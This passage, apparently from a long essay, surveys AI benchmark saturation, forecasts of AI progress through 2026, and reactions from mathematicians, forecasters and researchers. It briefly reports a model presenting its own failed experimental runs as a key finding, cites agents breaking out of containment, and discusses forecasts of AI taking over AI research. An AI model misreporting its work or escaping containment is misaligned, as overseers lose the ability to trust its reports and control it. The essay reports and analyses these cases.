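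To check whether the scores measure general ability, Epoch AI suggested finding an unusual test that no developer has prepared for and seeing whether scores on it follow the index. But nobody outside the companies knows what a model trained on, so outsiders can't tell which tests would be unusual for it.

Whether the scores measure general ability matters less for the arrival of general AI than it might seem. In a contingent world, somebody has to pay for each improvement on each benchmark. According to the post, this could in principle continue without limit as long as growth and investment continue. Companies with enough money could then build a system that does nearly everything people do without finding a single underlying ability, but progress would stop if the funding ran out.

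### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

If someone can prove a new theorem, we safely assume they can count coffee mugs. Exams for people routinely rely on such assumptions and test only the hard parts of a subject. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to find out how far such assumptions hold for models.

In earlier tests of stability, GPT-4o's score fell only a little when researchers reworded and shuffled multiple-choice questions, but fell a great deal when they added an irrelevant clause to school mathematics problems. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues ran each question several times on 18 models.

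The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Given four tries, they could solve every group of variants. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group, their average score dropped to 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. The weakest model among a representative twelve scored 18.6 percent by the same measure.

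Random errors would account for much of the drop in the leaders' scores. A model that is right 97 percent of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time, and longer runs less often. The stricter score therefore reveals no weakness that the 97 percent didn't already imply, but it does show how a 3 percent error rate affects someone who wants the model to complete a long chain of small tasks without supervision.

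The scores also depend on how the questions were selected, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd. They took their first examples from social media posts making fun of new models. A random sample of easy questions would give higher scores. They called a task easy if most people can do it, but most people would presumably make a few mistakes in 544 questions too.

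Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models think for longer helped much less with perception than with text. A person who makes a few percent of careless errors makes them more or less everywhere, but the models' errors cluster in one ability, while their best results are in another. We therefore can't infer from a model's exam score that it sees well, even if we could infer that about a person with the same score.

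### Long tasks

Another approach is to measure models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced such a measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models try the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes such tasks in much less than two hours.

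Time horizons have an advantage over exam scores because they have no upper limit. They were about an hour in March 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours. But the tasks used to measure them do run out. In February, METR (2026) described even an enlarged set as "nearly saturated", and its researchers had to write longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

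How far this applies to other work depends on the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, so that people and models have the same information. METR timed professionals who had about five years' experience but were new to each project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new freelancer could finish in two hours, and an employee who knows the code might need far less time.

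Time horizons also vary greatly by type of task. Epoch AI pointed out that leading systems could find facts in texts that would take a person days to read, but succeeded only a little over 40 percent of the time at simple computer chores that took people about two minutes. Those results are from an earlier generation of models, but they show how much the headline time horizon depends on which tasks the testers chose.

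Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the same criticism. It argues that METR's headline result should have been a chart in its own paper that split the tasks by how messy they were, meaning how much they resembled real work. No model at the time succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half. Those models had horizons of an hour or less, and METR had found that models were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. The criticism was therefore stronger about how capable the models were than about how fast they were improving.

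In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) raised a problem that affects nearly every benchmark. If a program can grade a task, a company can train its models on similar tasks. To write a gradable test that doesn't overstate the models' ability, testers would have to invent more realistic exercises than the companies have, and the companies have far more staff and money to create them.

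METR's November update therefore included work that no program can grade, and models did much worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, researchers had models design new evaluations for METR, and the staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were better at coding than at work that calls for judgment, and some of their abilities were still improving exponentially.

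### Can models do the job?

Epoch AI ran the most direct test, giving models its own work. The test, described by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, covered six models and 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and running a pilot experiment. They graded the work by the standards they apply to colleagues, and Epoch AI summed up the result as "not yet". Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average.

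The models failed in ways that exams rarely catch. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of its runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style. Both models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment.

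Hong and colleagues warn against reading a score of 65 percent as two-thirds of the way to automation. The requirements a model meets may be the easy ones, and a manager would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work. This standard is strict, since managers often send back people's work too, but it is the right one for deciding whether someone still has to check the result.

The test also has a bias, which Epoch AI discloses. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably most of the time and because it has partly automated that step in its own daily work. Dropping tasks that models can do holds the average down, as filtering did in Humanity's Last Exam. If Epoch AI keeps doing this, the score could stay near 65 percent while the share of the work that models can take over grows.

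In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six, including the two at the top of the Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee.

These results suggest that benchmark scores are a fair guide to which models are ahead but a poor guide to how close any model is to doing the job. In October the best models at Epoch AI's work were also at or near the top of its index, though the comparison covers only six models. But a model can score above 95 percent on GPQA Diamond and still hand in a pilot experiment that a colleague has to redo. The professional tasks in GDPval showed a similar gap in 2025. However, eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample of work, and they involve an unusual amount of judgment.

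### The end of the classic format

By May 2026, Epoch AI had concluded that the usual recipe for a reasoning benchmark was obsolete because too few problems that fit it were left. The recipe was to use text-only problems that have easily graded answers and that experts can solve within several hours but models can't. GPQA and most of the other tests that models have saturated followed this recipe.

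The proposed remedy was to give up at least one of the ingredients, for example by using pictures in a test. At a staff outing, Epoch AI's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The top models were right about 40 percent of the time, though the puzzle seems to take people well under half an hour. This fits the weakness in vision that Kelly and colleagues found six months later.

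A test can also measure ability beyond that of experts by using open problems whose solutions a program can check. Or it can give up easy grading and use judges from fields where people already judge each other's work. The olympiad's own graders judged AI systems in 2025, and the article suggests trying law reviews, short-story contests and conference best-paper awards next.

Even so, the article defends some kind of reasoning test, because when a model fails at a whole job, the failure alone doesn't show whether poor reasoning was the cause. The article gives less weight to trick questions. Some models still advised people to walk to a nearby car wash to get their car cleaned, but such mistakes were getting harder to find, and a model that made one during a longer task would probably notice it.

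Another suggestion was to make the tasks longer, for instance with card games that reward players for learning over many rounds. In May, the evidence that models could learn this way was patchy and mostly negative. By October, Epoch AI reported that the best models were winning more than 90 percent of their runs at the basic level of Slay the Spire, a card strategy game that they had struggled to beat six months before.

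## Were the scores a surprise, and who changed their mind?

The more a test result surprises someone, the more it should change their mind. When a model reaches a given score, a person who thought that was 2 percent likely has more to rethink than a person who thought it was 90 percent likely. People tend to remember having expected whatever happened, so memory is a poor guide to how surprised they were. Since 2021, though, several groups have asked people to write down their forecasts of benchmark scores in advance.

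### The 2021 contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley statistician who had helped make both MMLU and MATH, commissioned a forecasting competition on the prediction website Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each year up to 2025. When they started, the best score on MATH was about 7 percent. They expected it to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by 2025. The 2025 forecast startled Steinhardt, who wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50 percent.

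Google's Minerva scored 50.3 percent on MATH in June 2022, so models had made nearly as much progress in one year as the forecasters expected in four. On MMLU the forecasters expected 57 percent, and the best model scored 68. The forecasters had also stated how confident they were, and Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting one year in*, shows that both results fell far out in the tails of their predictions.

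The forecasters were more accurate on the other two benchmarks, which tested whether models could classify deliberately distorted pictures and short video clips. Both scores fell within the range they considered plausible, and models did worse on the distorted pictures than the forecasters had predicted. So the forecasters underestimated language models in particular, not AI in general.

The website may partly explain the misses, because it limited how wide a range a forecaster could enter. One participant had written in their notes, "Why is the max SD so low???" They thought that without the limit, there was a 40 percent chance the MMLU result would have been inside their 90 percent range. They were fairly sure the MATH result would still have been above their range.

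Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters, though nobody had recorded researchers' predictions. The forecasters had expected faster progress than he did, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. In July 2022, after an hour-long exercise with his research group, he began publishing his own forecasts and encouraged other groups to try the exercise.

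### What the superforecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise between June and October 2022. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, including experts in AI or other fields and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

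By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that came true:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
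| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Minerva's result came out early enough in the tournament for participants to learn from the 2021 forecasters' mistake, but they still guessed too low. The superforecasters, who had the best records, were the most surprised. Assuming that things will mostly go on as before works well for predicting elections and wars, but here it seems to have made their forecasts worse. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters must have done better on other questions.

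However, the surprises in the four rows aren't independent. People underestimated how fast language models would improve, and that one mistake would make all four forecasts too low.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some later forecasters did well. In a survey run between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people forecast the scores models would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. It was about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer chores, and 20 points too low on the hacking test Cybench.

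Others still predicted wrongly, including people who follow AI closely. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored his own predictions and other people's. He had argued in March 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and gave higher numbers than most of its members, but his numbers were still far too low.

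| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (survey median) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 (survey median) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 (survey median) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was too low, but by less than the scores suggest. When he made it, over 40 percent of the problems were faulty, and Epoch AI corrected them before models reached 94 percent. With the old answer key, a model that solved 94 percent of the sound problems and got no credit for the rest would have scored about 54 percent. By that estimate, the correction accounts for roughly two-thirds of the miss. Models still passed his forecast on the uncorrected test by the end of 2025, a year early.

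He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that scores on most tests rise slowly near zero and quickly in the middle, as in the formula behind Epoch AI's index. If a year's progress lifts the best score from 2 percent to 24 percent, extending a straight line gives 46 percent the year after, but the formula gives 83 percent for the same gain in capability.

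Forecasters were wrong about the benchmark scores but much better at predicting AI's effect on the economy. Most of the panel expected no large effects on national income or employment by now, and Todd writes that there have been none. The absence of large effects fits the finding that models with excellent scores still did poorly at Epoch AI's own work.

The forecasts that were furthest off were about research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey on when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7 percent. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and coming up with new ideas.

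The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved in November 2026. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to produce the proof, which runs to some 17 million lines of Lean. A month earlier, Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together in around 2050. Tao had followed AI's work in mathematics as closely as anyone, yet he was wrong by about 24 years. His guess is a more recent example of the kind of error that Yudkowsky illustrated with Wilbur Wright.

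### When progress was slower than predicted

Lists of forecasts that were too low can mislead, because whoever compiles them may pick the striking cases. Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026 the group graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure the pair later raised to about 75 percent. The scenario was extreme, though, and most other forecasters missed by more.

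Well-known people in the industry did worse. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an unsigned scorecard of the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026, four of which had failed. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one that came true was about a test, and predicted that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025.

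Five predictions are a small sample, and the ones that get attention are probably bolder than average. Todd, who looked at more forecasts, thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predict within six months takes six to eighteen. Still, the four failed predictions were all about AI replacing or surpassing people, while the one that came true was about a test score. Someone who had heard "general AI is near" from the same people every year could reasonably have stopped listening, and would then have missed when test results began to exceed the forecasts.

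### What moved Hinton and Bengio

Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and that he no longer did. The reasons he gave in interviews were mostly about how the models learn. A large language model has far fewer connections than a brain but stores much more knowledge than any one person has. It can pick up a new task from a few examples. Many copies of it can also learn different things and share them all at once, which people can't do. Hinton had spent decades trying to make computers learn as brains do, and he came to suspect that the computers' existing method was already better than the brain's. A Google model that could explain why a joke was funny had also impressed him.

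Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, said he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In July 2023 he told the US Senate that he and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take a few years or a few decades.

GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU in the same spring, which was already expert level by some estimates, but exam scores play little part in Hinton's and Bengio's explanations of why they changed their minds. Both were persuaded by seeing what the models could do and thinking about why they could do it. Yudkowsky's list of conditions for alarm included a machine that impressed researchers in conversation, which he expected only once general AI had arrived. Hinton and Bengio were impressed before then, and concluded only that general AI was closer than they had thought.

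### Did o3 change anyone's mind?

In late 2024, many people were arguing about whether AI progress had stalled. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, with record scores on FrontierMath and on Chollet's puzzles. Of all the test scores in this history, these came closest to serving as a warning, since even Chollet was surprised. The announcement came in the middle of the survey of 421 forecasters, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that this allowed a comparison of answers given before and after it.

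Some of the excitement wore off among people who study AI timelines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had thought there were fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with models perhaps managing software tasks by the summer that take a skilled person eight hours. In August, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that this hadn't happened. The length of task that models could do was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 over the longer run. He considered this somewhat faster than before but saw no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded the kind of training that produced o3.

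Greenblatt's conclusion was sensible given the evidence he had, but models passed eight hours by the following spring, less than a year behind schedule. People who had changed their forecasts after o3 and reversed the change after a quiet summer would have had to revise them again.

### The *Nature* comment

In February 2026 two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that general AI already existed. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), relied mainly on tests that models had passed. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Readers had preferred literary texts by language models to those by expert writers. Models had also reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad, solved problems from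 PhD exams, helped mathematicians prove theorems and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments then confirmed.

Most of these results had been public for half a year or more, so the argument depended more on the definition of general intelligence than on new evidence. Chen and colleagues assumed that people have general intelligence and asked what it takes to have it. They thought it unfair to require an AI to be perfect or to match every expert, because no person can do everything and people differ a great deal. They also criticized people who raise a new objection whenever a model overcomes the last one, calling this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

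The comment is the clearest case of scholars adding up test scores and concluding that general AI is here, and it persuaded few of the people who replied. One letter to *Nature* objected that the comment compares minds and models by their output, as if both were black boxes. The letter argued that people built the models and know that they predict the next piece of text, whereas our idea of intelligence comes from human minds. This objection doesn't depend on test scores, so no future score could refute it.

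A commenter on Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, was more willing to concede. The commenter was less optimistic about human-level AI than Chen and colleagues but thought that the familiar objections "no longer seem probative". The commenter's new objections were that models have no bodies, may lack emotional understanding, and have no life experience of their own. It's reasonable to drop an objection when the evidence goes against it, and the new objections may be better than the old ones. A critic could still call this another retreat, and whether that's fair depends on whether the commenter says what evidence would make them drop the new objections too.

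### Alexander's explanation

In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to explain why each milestone persuades so few people. "Strawberry" was the code name of OpenAI's o1, and Sakana is a company that had built an "AI scientist". Given a computer program, the AI scientist thinks up hypotheses about it, writes code to test them and reports the results in a scientific paper. Experts called the papers trivial and badly reasoned.

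An AI that writes scientific papers by itself would once have seemed like a turning point, but Alexander noticed that the one that arrived was bad and slightly funny. He predicted that it would gradually improve until one of its papers got past a real journal's reviewers, "and nobody will be convinced of anything". He expected the same with inventions. Someone would have an AI generate a million ideas and filter out the bad ones, and people would say this wasn't what they had meant by inventing.

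Alexander's account adds gradual progress to Yudkowsky's explanation of the AI effect. A machine that went from nothing to a good paper overnight might shock everyone, but if its papers improve from awful to poor to passable, no particular day stands out as shocking.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence post, revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That summer, as AI proved dozens of theorems, she decided she had been wrong. When she came to score the prediction, she found it more ambiguous than she had assumed, even though she had chosen the milestone herself only months before. She still changed her mind, and she also judged that her forecast for the length of software tasks had been too cautious by early March.

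### The mathematicians

Mathematicians are the best test of Alexander's pessimism, because they changed their minds quickly and in large numbers. In February 2026 the Fields medallist Martin Hairer thought mathematics was "quite safe", since he hadn't seen a language model come up with a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by computer scientists, quoted him without disagreeing, but warned that a few months earlier the blogger would have said AI had yet to prove a new theorem, which was no longer true. The post compared AI to an early-career graduate student.

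By October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) were writing in *Mathematics of the Future* that models had gained the ability to do mathematical research that year. They said a model could produce a decent, sometimes excellent, result within an hour with little or no help. They thought mathematicians could not go on working in the old way even if AI stopped improving that day. Both work in MIT's mathematics department, and their paper is mostly about practical questions, such as how to hire and teach people once a published proof is little evidence of who understood it.

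Three MIT doctoral students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of early-career mathematicians the same month. They had planned to survey only their own department, but the questionnaire spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions answered. When asked whether the chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months", 69.9 percent said down (Radar Digital, *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 2026) and 9 percent said up (Romero, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, 2026).

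About 76 percent of respondents expected AI to make it harder to get a job that could lead to tenure, and 77 percent felt less motivated to do research. Some had stopped talking about unfinished work because they feared a colleague would give the problem to a model. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was still working on and came back with an AI-generated proof.

People volunteered for the survey, and worried people are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about AI, so the true share may be well below 70 percent. The organisers acknowledge that the sample isn't representative. On the other hand, nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI released hundreds of proofs in October, and all of them came in before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

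The respondents were reacting to solved problems. The question covers the time since about mid-July, when a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had just appeared and models were settling one open question after another. Some respondents had also seen this firsthand. Of those who described how they used AI, 54 percent had used it to prove particular results and 13 percent to produce complete proofs. More than half disliked using it. According to DeepTech, about 17 percent of the respondents nevertheless paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT, many of them afraid of falling behind.

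Models had reached gold-medal scores at the olympiad a year before, and mathematicians had replied, correctly, that contest problems aren't research. That reply no longer applied once the models did research. Mathematicians can also judge a proof for themselves, while people outside the field have to take somebody's word for it. Alexander's slow approach did happen, from school sums to olympiads to forgotten papers to new theorems, but the last step came within a few months and affected people's own work.

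This fits another condition on Yudkowsky's list, that researchers' own jobs stop feeling difficult. But he was thinking of AI researchers, and mathematicians mostly changed their minds about mathematics. Baker, who uses AI to prove and formalise theorems, compares it to nuclear weapons in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), saying that it exists and the question is how to protect what matters. A graduate student who gives up on an academic career because of AI may have no opinion about when general AI will arrive.

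### The forecasters

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened them after new measurements of the length of software tasks that models could complete. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his forecast for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Here a test result did change a forecast, but the forecasters were specialists who had built a forecasting model around that test.

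By August they trusted the test less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew how long a task AI would have to manage before it could replace programmers, or whether any length would be enough. They turned to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and to the companies' revenue. Their forecast dates hardly moved, although AI had solved open problems in mathematics over the summer and the results were driving students out of the field. Perhaps people who forecast AI for a living had already expected something of the kind.

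Then in November METR, which had introduced the measure of task length, published a report on the pace of work inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the speedup. The AI Futures Project calculated from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the probability of such a large effect by that month had been less than 4 percent.

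Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called METR's report the biggest reason for their new forecast. They all now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI would be able to replace the best AI researchers before 2029, and the others had expected this later.

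This relies heavily on one estimate, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the low end, the same 80 percent would mean AI multiplied the pace by only about 1.2. The group published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in its modelling, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Simpler calculations also gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One of them used Epoch AI's index, so benchmark scores still contributed to the forecast.

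Others also changed their minds. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported that some experts now thought superintelligent AI might arrive within a year or so, and that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The article was about AI speeding up its own development, which suggests that these changes had the same cause. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said on a podcast that AI might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause.

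### Coxon's warning and the public

Public attention had risen two months earlier because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (Charles, 2026) covered the warning for the conservative political site Townhall on 9 September. Eight days later, an ABC station in Tallahassee carried *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), a national news story about people in the industry who feared the same. The story reached local television in Florida, which hardly ever covers benchmark results.

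Coverage doesn't show how many readers were concerned or believed the warning. The resignation also wasn't the only possible cause. Townhall filed its story under cyberattacks as well as AI risk, so security incidents were part of the news at the time. But anyone can understand a person resigning from a very good job, whereas a reader can't tell whether a score of 94 percent on FrontierMath is frightening.

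### Has any sign been generally accepted?

Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that people would go on disputing every sign of general AI until one was running, and so far he has been right. In the week of Coxon's warning, Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its governance, argued in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)* (2026) that what Coxon warned of would not happen in the next six months, and that elections, wars, climate and inequality were the real risks. She acknowledged what the technology could do, listing its achievements in energy and medicine. But a higher score or another theorem wouldn't change her view that superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years that people have had writing, and that there is therefore no arrival to be alarmed about.

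His prediction has held less well for narrower claims. Few mathematicians would now dispute that AI can do research in their field, though a Fields medallist could still do so in February. The idea that everyone waits for an alarm before reacting also fits poorly with what happened, since many people became concerned early and for different reasons. Hinton was persuaded by how the models learn, young mathematicians by the problems AI had solved, and forecasters by a report on one company's speed. This looks more like the gradual spread of concern that Katja Grace described.

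The METR report did work somewhat as a warning, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been talking about their internal pace for some time, and he asked whether people had really needed "three people from METR" to believe them. He also thought some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of an AI that could take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below one half.

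If he is right that most of the evidence was already there, then METR's report did for forecasters what Yudkowsky said a fire alarm does. A reputable outside group said publicly what the evidence showed, so nobody else had to worry about being the first to say it. This worked only among people who read METR's reports, and Mowshowitz's post still had a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics".

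## Was it a mistake not to be alarmed?

Yudkowsky wanted people to act before any alarm sounded, but he also gave one of the best reasons to stay calm about a machine's first successes. Because of what he called adverse selection, the first impressive task a machine completes will usually be one whose difficulty people had overestimated.

Suppose experts list ten feats and think each requires an AI with a strength of 100 on some scale. They are right on average, but the true requirements run from 55 to 145 in steps of ten. When a machine achieves the first feat, its strength is 55, but anyone who trusts the list will think it is 100. By the fifth feat its strength is 95, so that estimate is nearly right. Adverse selection therefore justifies discounting the first success on a list, but hardly the fifth. But benchmark makers kept replacing the tests that models had passed, and the first success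 on a new list is again likely to be the task whose difficulty people most overestimated.

The mathematical olympiad fits this argument well. In the podcast episode *Grant Sanderson* (2026), the host Dwarkesh Patel recalls that three years earlier he asked Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won olympiad gold would simply be AGI. Sanderson answered that it would be another benchmark. He now explains that people can train for much of the olympiad, and that since 2024 a brute-force program has been able to solve the geometry problems, in as little as nineteen seconds. He thinks AI would have won gold in 2024 if the exam had contained more geometry and less combinatorics.

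### Tests made of failures

Adversarial filtering makes scores rise steeply after almost any progress. Suppose a model faces a pool of 1,000 questions. It always answers 600 correctly, gets another 200 right half the time and can't do the remaining 200, so it scores about 70 percent. The test makers keep only the 300 questions it missed, 100 of them through bad luck, so its starting score on the filtered test is zero. If the same model tries those 300 questions again, it will score about 17 percent without having improved. A better model that always answers the 200 uncertain questions correctly, and solves 50 of the 200 that the first model couldn't do, will score 85 percent on the whole pool, a gain of 15 points. On the filtered test it will score 50 percent, a gain of 50 points.

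The United Nations University cites a 30-point gain in one year on Humanity's Last Exam as a sign that capability is surging. Of 70,000 attempted questions, 13,000 passed the exam's filter. If the exam is typical of those 13,000, a 30-point gain means that models can answer about 3,900 more of the 70,000, or under 6 percent. Those additional questions are difficult, so the gain is more impressive than 6 percent sounds, but much less dramatic than 30 points suggests.

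Filtering explains only some of this history. Nobody filtered MMLU, MATH or the first ARC-AGI puzzles against language models, and scores on all three rose to the top anyway. Filtering also makes only the first part of a rise easy. To get from 50 to 100 percent in the example, a model must solve the 150 questions that neither earlier model could do.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor made an influential case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument hardly depends on the quality of benchmarks. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But they think its effects will take decades to spread, because companies have to turn each new ability into products, retrain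 their staff and reorganise the work, and governments have to write laws for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, contrast general AI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could miss the explosion, and it changed the world at once. They don't expect general AI to be obvious when it arrives or to have immediate effects. A definition based on its effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, can't be tested in a laboratory. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on people. A definition based on benchmarks encourages companies to build systems that score well on them without being useful. So a company's announcement that it has built general AI would be no guide to what anyone should do.

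They also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (what people allow it to do). They argue that people can choose to keep AI under human oversight however capable it becomes.

Narayanan restated the case in July at a leading machine learning conference, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. He also complained that the public tends to read rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI agents will soon take everyone's jobs. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor added an essay to the list on their website. It argues that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, though they called its two case studies "early evidence". In October, Narayanan argued on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power*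 (2026) that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for their history to serve as a guide.

The argument is strongest about jobs and the economy, where even people who expected fast progress have seen no large effects so far. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is partly because AI systems are unreliable. They want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because it has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

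This argument is weaker about power. In his 2026 post *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson counts AI agents breaking out of containment among the old prophecies that have come true. An agent that breaks out has gained power that nobody chose to give it. People can decide to keep AI as a tool, but that decision only works if they can contain the AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged in 2025 that they could be wrong about self-improvement, and they wanted early warning systems for it. METR's November report on how fast Anthropic was progressing is such a warning. Someone who accepted their whole framework and ignored every exam score could still find that report alarming.

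### A horse that did arithmetic

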